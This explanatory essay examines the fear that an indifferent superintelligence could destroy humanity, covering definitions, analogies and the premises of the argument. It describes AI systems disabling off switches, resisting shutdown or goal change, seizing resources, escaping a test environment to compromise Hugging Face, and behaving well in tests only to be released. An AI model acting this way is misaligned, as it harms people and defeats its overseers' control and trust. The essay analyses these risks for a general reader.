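# The fear of an indifferent superintelligence and public opposition to building AGI

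## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and the fear in outline

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Since at least 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, some scientists and technologists have warned that such a system could wipe out humanity. In the best-known version of the warning, the system would kill people without hating them, because they were in the way or because it had another use for the things they need to live. Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk voiced similar worries, as Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* recounts, while other researchers called the subject a distraction from harms AI was already causing.

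### Models, agents and alignment

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question or a photograph, and produces an output, such as an answer or a label. Most of today's models learn from data rather than being written rule by rule by programmers. The fear of superintelligence is mostly about AI agents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, defines an agent as a system that carries out complex tasks adaptively, uses tools and acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files, do things on the web or hand jobs to other agents. A system that decides which letters to send, sends them and follows up on the replies is an agent, whereas a model that drafts a letter on request is not much of one.

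Bengio and colleagues define alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and misalignment as its propensity to use them in ways that conflict with those. They leave open whether the intentions that count are the developer's, the user's, a community's or everybody's, so a system could do exactly what its maker wanted and still be misaligned with the rest of the world. Because alignment describes a tendency and not a level of skill, a weak chatbot can be badly misaligned and do very little damage.

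Engineers can end up with a misaligned system without anyone meaning harm, for instance by giving it the wrong goal. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, imagines a self-driving car whose only instruction is to reach the airport as quickly as possible. The passenger arrives covered in vomit, and possibly in legal trouble if the car hit anyone on the way. This is goal misspecification, in which the stated objective only roughly matches what the developer intended. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to spot, because the system learns a goal that fits everything in its training but fails in a new setting. A cleaning robot trained only in unfurnished flats might learn to throw out whatever is on the floor, and nobody would notice the problem until it threw out a child's toys.

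Misalignment becomes frightening when it is combined with loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction, along with unreliability, and separate it from malicious use, where a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Someone who tells a pollster that AI scares them could mean either loss of control or malicious use.

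### Why people disagree about AGI

Bengio and colleagues define AGI as equalling or surpassing people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than "most intellectual work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the forecasting literature, compares several rival definitions, which differ in more than the number of tasks required. OpenAI's founding charter uses an economic definition, which leaves it unclear which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". Expert surveys have often asked instead about machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Some researchers borrow from psychometrics, dividing intelligence into ten domains such as reasoning, memory and perception, and give AI systems adapted versions of human tests. Others define AGI by agency and the ability to generalise, or by measurable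 effects on the whole economy rather than by the machine's abilities.

A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described leading systems as "jagged", meaning strong at code and expert-level science questions but weak at counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. Such a system might do a lot of paid desk work and still fail a battery of tests.

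*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that it is unclear which humans "human-level" refers to, because people differ so much in schooling, culture and the tools available to them. There is also no agreed list of tasks, or agreed budget of time and resources. The paper concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. That seems right for formal theory, though plenty of useful words have imprecise meanings. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that intelligence defined by comparison with humans should not be called "general", because human intelligence is itself limited and specialised. This second objection has little bearing on the fear of superintelligence, which is about whether a system can outdo people at the things that give people control over their surroundings. A system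 could do that without being general in any deep sense.

Commercial interests make AGI even harder to define. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), many definitions come from the companies that sell the systems, and each company's definition gets mixed up with the features of its own best model. Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI, on the grounds that her company's model Claude writes code about as well as its top engineers. Others made a similar claim about language models in 2023. Meanwhile, investors were funding AGI as a future goal. OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 explicitly to fund AGI research, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

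Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", a definition that mentions neither consciousness nor feelings. The boundary between superintelligence and AGI is also unclear, which can have legal consequences. According to a summary reported in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), a US bill to ban superintelligence covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Most writers would call a system that only matches human performance AGI.

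### The fear

The fear is that a superintelligence could destroy humanity without any ill will, much as a crew clearing a field for a suburb destroys ant colonies that most of its members never notice. Torres used this comparison to explain the danger, and Hawking had used a similar one in 2015, about a dam and a flooded anthill. In the feared scenario, a company builds a system far more capable than any person or institution. Its makers try to give it good goals but get them slightly wrong, so it pursues something in which human welfare has no weight of its own. Whatever the goal is, having more energy and materials would probably help the system achieve it, and so would not being switched off. People need the same energy and materials, and they might try to switch the system off. If it is better than they are at getting its way, they lose, and perhaps all of them die.

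In many accounts of this fear, AI progress speeds up. Torres points out that AI systems, unlike cars, can help design better versions of themselves, and each improvement may make the next one quicker. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement. In its full form, an AI system trains a more powerful successor with no human help. In these accounts, a system that reached the level of AGI might not stay there for long.

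### AI systems in late 2026

When Bostrom's book was fairly new, a common reply was that superintelligence was too far off to worry about. Oren Etzioni, then the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote that many researchers put it "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The roboticist Rodney Brooks compared the worry to seeing a more efficient car engine and concluding that warp drives were close. Undark noted at the time that this reply misses part of Bostrom's case, since he wrote in his preface that no part of it depended on a breakthrough being near. Distance still matters to politics, because few legislators will spend effort on a machine that nobody expects to see. By late 2026, it had become much harder to argue that superintelligence was far off.

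The main reason is the evidence that AI now speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from mid-August to late October 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was "about twice", though it said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident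 that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

This is not full recursive self-improvement, because Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants. The index may also exaggerate the real gain, since it covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

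Two other events in 2026 gave people more concrete examples to consider. In late July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as MeriTalk reports. An agent that escapes from a test is very far from one that ends humanity, but the incident makes "loss of control" easier to picture. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude's help. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s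 Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Whether a system that can do this counts as AGI depends on the definition, but the result is hard to reconcile with Brooks's car-engine analogy.

By 20 November, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) was describing fears of an impending AI catastrophe as higher than ever in policy circles, largely because of METR's findings. California had just unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, and a revised federal bill named self-improving AI as a category of catastrophic risk. The Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

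### Soundness, belief and opposition

Someone who asks whether the fear of an indifferent superintelligence is right, or whether it matters, could be asking any of three things:

- whether the argument is sound
- whether the public believes it
- whether believing it leads people to oppose the building of AGI

A poll in which many respondents call AI a threat to humanity is weak evidence that the argument about an indifferent superintelligence persuaded them. People can come to fear AI through films, news of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, or a chief executive's alarming remarks on television, without ever considering the comparison with building sites and ants. They may also have a different disaster in mind, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed virus. Such a poll also gives no evidence that the argument is correct. That depends on whether its premises are true and its conclusion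 follows from them, and the evidence has to come from reasoning about goals and power, and from what AI systems actually do.

People can just as easily believe in the danger without opposing AGI. A person might accept that superintelligence could kill everyone and still want it built, because they think the odds are small and the cures for disease worth the risk, or because they expect a rival country to build it anyway. Others might accept the danger but care more about paying the rent. Even people who act on the fear disagree about whether to develop AI more slowly, stop until some condition is met, or prohibit it permanently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September 2026 that urged the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* points out that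 his own company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. His worry could still be sincere, since he was asking for all the leading laboratories to slow down together.

Some people oppose AI without having any view on superintelligence. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports, citing another source, that voters in the American midterm elections of November 2026 decided on roughly 45 local measures about data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones. The voters' main complaints were utility bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

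## Indifference, hostility and pest control told apart

A powerful agent can kill weaker beings without hating them, either as a side effect or on purpose. A road crew that paves over an ants' nest has nothing against the ants and isn't trying to kill them. A householder who puts down ant poison probably doesn't hate ants either, but is trying to kill them. Writers on superintelligence use both examples, often as if they were the same, though the ants would need different things to happen to survive each one.

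### Four attitudes towards one village

Imagine a village in a valley, and an agent that would win any fight with the villagers. The agent plans to build a dam.

- A malevolent agent wants the villagers to suffer or die for its own sake. It would flood the valley even if it had no use for the water, and if they fled to higher ground it would go after them.
- An indifferent agent gives their welfare no weight of its own. It builds wherever the dam is cheapest. If that is this valley, the villagers drown, and if the next valley is slightly cheaper, they may never hear about the dam.
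- An instrumentally hostile agent attacks the villagers because they are in the way. Perhaps they have blocked the access road, or own enough dynamite to breach the wall. It drives them out or kills them, and loses interest once they can't interfere.
- An agent with partial care gives their welfare some weight, though less than they would like. It might pay for new houses, or move the dam a mile at modest expense. If the village stands on the only good site, it may build there anyway.

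Suppose the agent ranks its plans by G + wH, where G is how well a plan serves the agent's own goal, H is how well the villagers fare, and w is the weight the agent gives to their welfare. A malevolent agent has a negative w, an indifferent agent has a w of zero, and an agent with partial care has a small positive w. Instrumental hostility can arise at any of these values, when the villagers' freedom lowers G by enough. An indifferent agent will then attack them much as one that hated them would, and even an agent with partial care could do so if the villagers threatened enough of what it wanted.

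The villagers' best response also depends on w. Pleading can only help if w is positive. Giving up the dynamite might satisfy an agent that attacked them because of it, unless the agent also needs the valley. If the agent is indifferent, they mostly have to hope that the cheap site is somewhere else.

### Bystanders, raw material, obstacles and pests

An agent's indifference could harm people in four ways. They could be bystanders, killed by a side effect of something the agent does for other reasons, as when a dam floods the land behind it. They could be raw material, if the agent has a use for their bodies or for the land, energy and food they live on. They could be obstacles, if they are able to defeat its plans, for instance by switching it off or building a rival. And they could be pests, if they are a recurring nuisance that can't defeat its plans but that it still finds worth suppressing.

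Asking what the agent would gain if the people vanished overnight helps tell these cases apart. If they were bystanders, it would gain nothing, since a road crew gets the same road with or without ants. If they were obstacles, it would gain safety, and if they were pests, a continuing loss would end. If they were raw material, the answer would depend on what the agent wanted from them. It would be better off if it wanted their farmland, but would lose some of what it wanted if that was the matter in their bodies. Bystanders and raw material are also hard to separate when the agent wants land, because a dam builder needs the valley floor but has no use for whoever lives on it.

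Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives an example of people as obstacles in his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017). He imagines a robot whose only objective is to fetch a coffee. The robot works out that it will fail if someone switches it off ("you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead"), so it disables its off switch and then tasers the other customers in Starbucks who might interfere. It gains nothing from their pain, and a customer who had left before it arrived would have been safe.

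People can also be in more than one of these positions at once. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, which Undark retells, someone tells an AI to make as many paper clips as possible. The AI might turn everything into paper clips, including people, and it would also want to get rid of people because they could switch it off. If people were only obstacles, the AI could stop after disarming them, but it could still use them as material, so surrendering wouldn't save them.

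Obstacles and pests both provoke deliberate action, but they differ mainly in that an agent can deal with an obstacle once, while pests come back. The response to pests therefore has to be a standing policy of traps, poison and fences, aimed at a population rather than individual animals. Such a policy need not end in extermination, because someone who only wants the nuisance to stop will tolerate the last few pests if finding them is more trouble than leaving them alone.

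### Where the comparisons come from

The pest comparison was in print by February 2001. Hugo de Garis, who then ran a Brussels laboratory that was trying to build an artificial brain, used the word "artilects" for artificial intellects vastly beyond the human level. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he wrote that artilects might one day decide "for whatever reason" that humanity was "so inferior and such a pest" that they should exterminate it. The better-known wording, "grossly inferior pests", comes from his later conference paper, *The Artilect War*. Both times he attributed the worry to the "Terrans", his name for the people who would oppose building artilects and, he predicted, go to war over it. He called himself both a Terran and a supporter of building artilects.

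De Garis never explained what people would do to annoy an artilect, and this is the weak point of his argument. He relied on their inferiority, which explains why extermination would be easy but not why an artilect would bother. He put the artilects' mental capacities at trillions of trillions of times the human level, and it is hard to think of a nuisance that people could cause to something so far beyond them. In the later paper he also mentioned a happier possibility, in which the artilects leave the planet in search of bigger things and ignore "puny humans". In his account, then, the same gap could lead to either extermination or complete neglect, depending on whether people are a nuisance, which he didn't discuss.

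Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote the line about atoms in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2006), a chapter he drafted for a 2008 Oxford University Press volume. People usually cite it by the later date. The AI neither hates you nor loves you, he wrote, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The passage describes an AI that has mastered molecular nanotechnology and can rearrange all the matter in the solar system, so it would not need robot armies. The line therefore assumes that the AI has almost total command of matter and a goal that can always use more of it.

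Yudkowsky later put the same thought to the economist Bryan Caplan in economic terms. In the version Caplan (2016) quotes, leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost, because the machine forgoes whatever else it could have made from the same atoms. For human bodies alone, it would forgo very little. All living people together weigh perhaps 450 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth. The line makes more sense as a remark about everything people need to live. Muehlhauser and Bostrom read it this way in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, where they quote it directly after saying that a superintelligent machine would want the resources people depend on.

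Writers have used gorillas to make different points. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, used them in November 2012 to explain why he was helping to found a centre for the study of extinction-level risks. He argued in the University of Cambridge's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* (2012) that gorillas are dying out because people control the environment in ways that suit people, and that active hostility has little to do with it. Two years later, Bostrom's book used gorillas to make a point about dependence. According to the summary on the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) page, the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and the fate of humans would come to depend on superintelligent machines in the same way. A species that depends on another like this might do well or badly.

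Russell coined the phrase "the gorilla problem" in his 2017 talk and returned to it in his book *Human Compatible*. Emmons quotes the opening of the relevant chapter, in which the gorillas' ancestors accidentally created the lineage that led to modern humans, about ten million years ago. In this comparison, unlike those with ants and atoms, the weaker party brings the stronger one into being. According to The Next Web, Russell asks whether people can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" among machines much more intelligent than they are. People could lose both and survive, a bit like gorillas in a well-run reserve. The comparison assumes that one species controls another because of its intelligence.

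In written answers to questions on Reddit in October 2015, Hawking said the real risk of AI "isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who is probably not an "evil ant-hater", but if there is an anthill in the region to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". The full exchange is in Tegmark (2015), *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*.

The ants in the dam comparison are clearly bystanders. The comparison assumes that the builder wants the land where they live, and that moving the dam would cost more than the builder would pay to save them. But a dam floods only one valley and ants in other valleys survive, so the comparison explains how a colony could be lost, but not a species. To threaten all of humanity, the project would have to cover nearly the whole planet. Hawking came closer to this case in another answer, in which an AI takes people's resources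 to help it reach some other goal, making them raw material as well as bystanders.

A writer could use all of these comparisons correctly and still be wrong about AI.

### Mosquitoes, ants and gorillas

People's hostility to mosquitoes is instrumental, even when there is feeling behind it. Mosquitoes are pests because they bite, some carry malaria, and they come back every year. People say they hate them, and some would like to wipe out whole species, which can look like malevolence. But if mosquitoes stopped biting and spreading disease, most people would forget about them, as they forget about most harmless insects. People can also be hostile to mosquitoes while giving their welfare no weight at all.

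Ants are a more useful test, because the same species can be a pest in one place and not in another. People who put out ant bait in the kitchen usually leave a nest at the far end of the garden alone. Whether an animal is a pest therefore depends on how its behaviour affects somebody's plans, not on its species or intelligence. Ants under a planned road don't affect anyone's plans, so nobody poisons them before work begins, but the construction kills them anyway.

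An indifferent agent has a reason to suppress people as pests if letting them carry on as they are would hinder it more than suppressing them would. If people don't hinder it at all, it has no such reason, however easy suppression might be.

People who are weak but not completely harmless have less reason for comfort. A much stronger agent could probably suppress them with very little effort, so even a small nuisance might be reason enough, just as a householder will spray half a dozen ants because the can is already under the sink. People who can still sabotage data centres are at least a nuisance, and people who can build a second superintelligence could be a real obstacle, even if they can't hurt the first one directly. Only beings that can do nothing of the kind are safe from pest control, and they could still lose their homes to a road or their food to some other use.

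People's position might change as the gap in power grows. They are obstacles to a system while they can still switch it off. Once the system has secured itself, they might be pests while they can still tinker and sabotage. If it got so far ahead that nothing they did made any difference, they would be bystanders or raw material. The word "pests" fits this last stage worst, but De Garis applied it to people facing machines of almost unlimited superiority.

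Gorillas belong in nearly every category. They are bystanders to the mobile phone trade. A book review in Times Higher Education notes that extracting materials for phones endangers their habitat. Hardly anyone who buys a phone intends this. Gorillas are also something like raw material. The Jane Goodall Institute's *Lost in the Mist* describes them as constant targets of armed people who want to harm or capture them. They are seldom pests. Hockings, in *Apes in the Anthropocene*, contrasts them with large carnivores, which people fear and want to exterminate because they threaten livestock and human safety. Apes rarely seem dangerous in that way, so they provoke much less hostility.

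Some people care about gorillas. A 2014 WUNC essay on Bostrom's comparison describes a tension between clandestine hunting and efforts to preserve these animals. John Robinson of the Wildlife Conservation Society, quoted by the Jane Goodall Institute, expected people to eventually pay to conserve the great apes, but added that the apes "really are down to the wire". People have been somewhat less hostile to gorillas because they are harmless, but the gorillas' forests are still not secure.

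Part of the difficulty is that humanity isn't a single agent with a single w. The people who would pay to save gorillas are mostly not the people who set the snares or dig the mines. A lone superintelligence might have one consistent attitude towards everyone, and then the mixed treatment gorillas get from millions of people would be a poor guide to how it would treat us. With several competing AI systems, our situation would be closer to the gorillas'.

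### The hateful machine of the films

Russell (2019) describes the usual film plot, in which a humanoid robot becomes conscious and decides to hate humans. A malevolent machine like this has to keep people in mind and spend effort on hurting them even where it gains nothing. It might keep some of them alive to go on hurting them, which an indifferent machine would have no reason to do.

Fear of an indifferent superintelligence assumes much less about the machine than fear of a hostile one. Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, had argued that fear of an "evil" superintelligence projects human traits such as vengeance and bellicosity onto computers. Torres replied that emotions are irrelevant, because a driverless bulldozer with its throttle jammed open can wreck a city without having any. Shermer's point is a fair criticism of the film plot, but not of the dam and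 anthill example, which doesn't involve vengeance. Torres also claimed that no serious AI expert worries about an "evil" superintelligence taking over. That may be slightly too strong, because de Garis led AI laboratories and wrote about machines that might exterminate people as inferior pests. Contempt for a pest is still different from hatred, though.

In some films, too, the machine harms people without hating them. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL, turns on the crew, and Russell reads this as a conflict between HAL's mission and the crew's objectives. On that reading, the astronauts are obstacles, like the customers in the coffee shop.

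An AI's lack of hatred doesn't make it less dangerous, although people sometimes assume it does. Hawking's anthill analogy was a reply to a teacher who regularly had what she called "The Terminator Conversation" with her students. She told them that AI software has no motives and no "evil morality", and only tries, ruthlessly, to optimise a function that people wrote. She therefore thought that the media had overblown the danger, and that the real problem was the unpredictability of any complex code. In the exchange, which Tegmark published, Hawking agreed that AI wouldn't be malicious, but still thought that the arrival of human-level AI was likely to be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

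## The argument that an indifferent superintelligence would destroy us

Indifference alone doesn't make a machine dangerous. A pocket calculator gives human welfare no weight, and nobody worries about calculators. To get from an indifferent superintelligence to a dead or powerless humanity, the argument needs several further claims, which its supporters don't always state. In full, it runs roughly as follows:

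1. People will build superintelligent agents.
2. The goals of those agents will give human welfare little or no weight.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to stop you.
4. People hold resources that the agents could use, and people can interfere with them.
5. The agents will be able to overcome human resistance.
6. Therefore, the agents will kill people or permanently take control away from them.

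The conclusion covers both human extinction and the loss of all human control over the future, which people could survive. The premises make this conclusion likely at best, because an agent could have something to gain from seizing everything, and the power to do it, yet expect to do better by trading with people or leaving them alone. Critics have also attacked each of the premises.

### Building superintelligent agents

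The human brain has to fit inside a skull, runs on about 20 watts, and depends on neurons that fire at most hundreds of times a second. Computers have none of these limits. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith concluded that human abilities are nowhere near the best possible, and that other systems could very probably learn, reason and solve problems much better.

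People also have commercial reasons to build agents rather than tools that wait for instructions. Many valuable jobs involve making a plan, acting on it and changing it when something goes wrong. Carlsmith estimated an 80 per cent chance that people would have strong incentives to build highly capable systems that make plans and understand how power works, if they could build them.

The usual objection is that software can be useful without wanting anything. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a machine that plays chess, writes emails and directs air traffic would need to want to do any of these things. Most of our technology has desires only in a loose, metaphorical sense. Carlsmith's remaining 20 per cent came mainly from a similar possibility, that many tasks don't need a system that both makes plans and understands how power works. Collections of specialised systems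 might do them, for example.

This objection is weaker than it was in 2021, because companies now run AI agents for days at a time on a single task. None of these agents is superintelligent, and people might still decide never to build one that is. That would make the first premise false, as many people who accept the rest of the argument hope.

### Goals that leave people out

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An AI could be very good at all three and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

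Bostrom argued that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to understand moral facts, even if those facts are objective and move anyone who fully understands them. This is a reply to many people's first reaction, which is that a really intelligent being would realise that killing everyone is wrong. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting all his dental work booked for Tuesdays. Carlsmith's example is an AI programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but wouldn't make it see that it ought to win.

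These replies rebut the idea that intelligence guarantees kindness. But they show only that an indifferent superintelligence is possible, and the argument holds only if one is likely. Carlsmith noted that the thesis applies only "in principle", so intelligence and good goals might still tend to go together in practice, a point he credited to the philosopher David Chalmers. Bostrom gave one reason to expect bad goals. He thought an AI with a simple aim, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

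He was writing before large language models. Developers now start by training a model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and then train it further to give answers that people approve of. Such a system has been trained on most of what people have written about fairness, cruelty and regret, so it would be odd if it cared only about sand. Gallow makes a more general objection. He suggests that if developers train an AI for a particular task, it is more likely to want to do that task than to have some goal far removed from it.

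Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answered this objection in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than designing them, so training rewards good behaviour without determining the system's goals. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. On this view, a model might learn exactly what people value, in order to predict and please them, and still have different goals.

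Their comparison shows that training can produce motives that differ from what it selected for, but not how much they will differ. Most people who drink diet cola still eat nourishing food, so their tastes have only partly diverged from what evolution selected for. Also, nobody was there to check evolution's results and correct them, whereas developers can test a model, find a fault and retrain it. Carlsmith thought it plausible that selecting very strongly against visible power-seeking during training would help a great deal. He also worried that a system might behave well in tests in order to be released, in which case developers would be correcting only the faults it let them see.

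The premise seems most doubtful in its extreme form, where the AI gives human welfare no weight. An AI that learned a distorted version of human values might give it some weight, though a small weight might not be enough to protect people.

### Why resources and survival would help

Suppose an AI wants only to calculate digits of pi. It can calculate more digits with more computers, and it will stop calculating them if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal. It therefore has reasons to want computers, to stay switched on and to keep its goal, although it values none of these things for their own sake.

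In two 2008 papers, Stephen Omohundro called such tendencies "basic drives", which an advanced AI would have unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have reason to fill out a tax return, whatever else they want from life, but hardly anyone feels an urge to do it. His own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His 2014 book listed five: survival, keeping one's goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

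Gallow objects that this argument confuses what is useful to have with what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, he says, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the effort to him. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible has no reason to improve its own mind or hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

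Gallow then tests the thesis with decision theory, using an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. He represents each set of desires she could have as a function that assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes she would like more. He assumes that we know nothing about Sia's desires, so he spreads probability over all these functions. He then gives her a choice between *n* actions and asks whether any of them has a better than 1/*n* chance of being the one she would rationally choose. If one does, different goals converge on it in at least a weak sense.

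Gallow finds that Sia would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or gathering resources. He concludes that the tendencies he does find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe "at best weakly".

Other critics dispute particular parts of the thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that has given up a goal isn't failing to pursue it, because the agent no longer has that goal. If this is right, an AI might let people correct a goal they got wrong, although Gallow's results do favour preserving desires. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote"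 a goal, and criticises the two main accounts. David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) criticises mathematical results meant to show that AI agents would tend to seek power.

Gallow's result depends heavily on drawing the desires at random. A random desire is about as likely to favour a world without Sia as a world with her, so random desires give her little reason to survive. Companies instead want systems that finish long, difficult jobs, and an agent can seldom do that after someone has switched it off. For goals of this kind, Omohundro and Bostrom seem largely right.

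However, if developers' choices make an AI's goals predictable enough to support instrumental convergence, they might also make those goals less alien than the argument assumes. The argument then requires an AI with the ambitious, long-term goals developers want but without most of the concern for people they also want. That could happen, but it is a more specific prediction than one about "almost any goal", and a more useful one to debate.

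### Resources people hold and ways they could interfere

People control nearly all the world's land, power stations and computers, and for now they can switch AI systems off. An AI with large plans might therefore treat people as obstacles or competitors. Carlsmith points out that this could give it reason to harm them even if it had no use for the atoms in their bodies.

How much this matters depends on what the AI wants. The AI fetching milk needs almost nothing that people would miss, but the one calculating pi could always use more computers. Gallow similarly argues that if power means being able to pursue your own ends effectively, we can't say what power would be for Sia without knowing what she wants, and we have no reason to assume that more power for her means less for humanity.

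Wanting power also needn't lead to extermination. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which seek power without destroying all their competitors. They suggest that a state may care at least modestly about the welfare of people elsewhere. States also hold back because their rivals can retaliate, but that threat would do much less to restrain a superintelligence that had nothing to fear from anyone. The comparison is therefore more reassuring about AI systems that are roughly our equals than about a superintelligence.

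### Overcoming human resistance

The usual defence of this premise is that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, as in Russell's gorilla problem, and that something more intelligent than people would dominate them in turn. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists some objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but hardly dominate them. Human dominance may owe more to culture, which lets people store knowledge and pass it on, than to the ability of individual brains. Carlsmith, who takes the comparison seriously, admits that it is "far from airtight", noting that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them.

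Culture may not give people much of an advantage over AI, since AI systems can read what people have written and share what they learn with each other. Carlsmith also describes advantages that AI systems might have over people. Copies of one system might coordinate much better than human groups do, and a system could get people to work for it by paying, persuading or threatening them. In an open conflict, it could keep backup copies and might not need air, food or a habitable climate. It might not have to fight, because it could gain a great deal of power by selling goods and services that people wanted.

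A superintelligence would also face obstacles that intelligence alone can't remove. Developing new technology is often slow because it takes laboratories, workers and physical experiments. AI Impacts points out that companies are more capable than individuals in many ways and haven't wiped anyone out, so anyone making the argument has to explain why AI would be different. Carlsmith answers that companies still consist of people, with human limits and values.

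People might also learn from early failures. Carlsmith expects that AI systems could steal money or seize infrastructure, doing serious damage that people then manage to contain, and that such incidents would lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. He sees precedents in nuclear accidents, which helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and in human cloning, which people have held back from mainly for ethical reasons. But learning takes time, and people might have very little time if AI systems were improving quickly with the help of other AI systems. A system with long-term goals could also behave well for years after its release and seize power only when resistance no longer mattered.

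### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith divided his version of the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what power would do for them. His last claim is about existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not it kills everyone.

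The table's right-hand column shows what the overall probability would be if one claim were certain and the other five estimates stayed the same.

| Claim | Carlsmith's estimate | Overall probability if this claim were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
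| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
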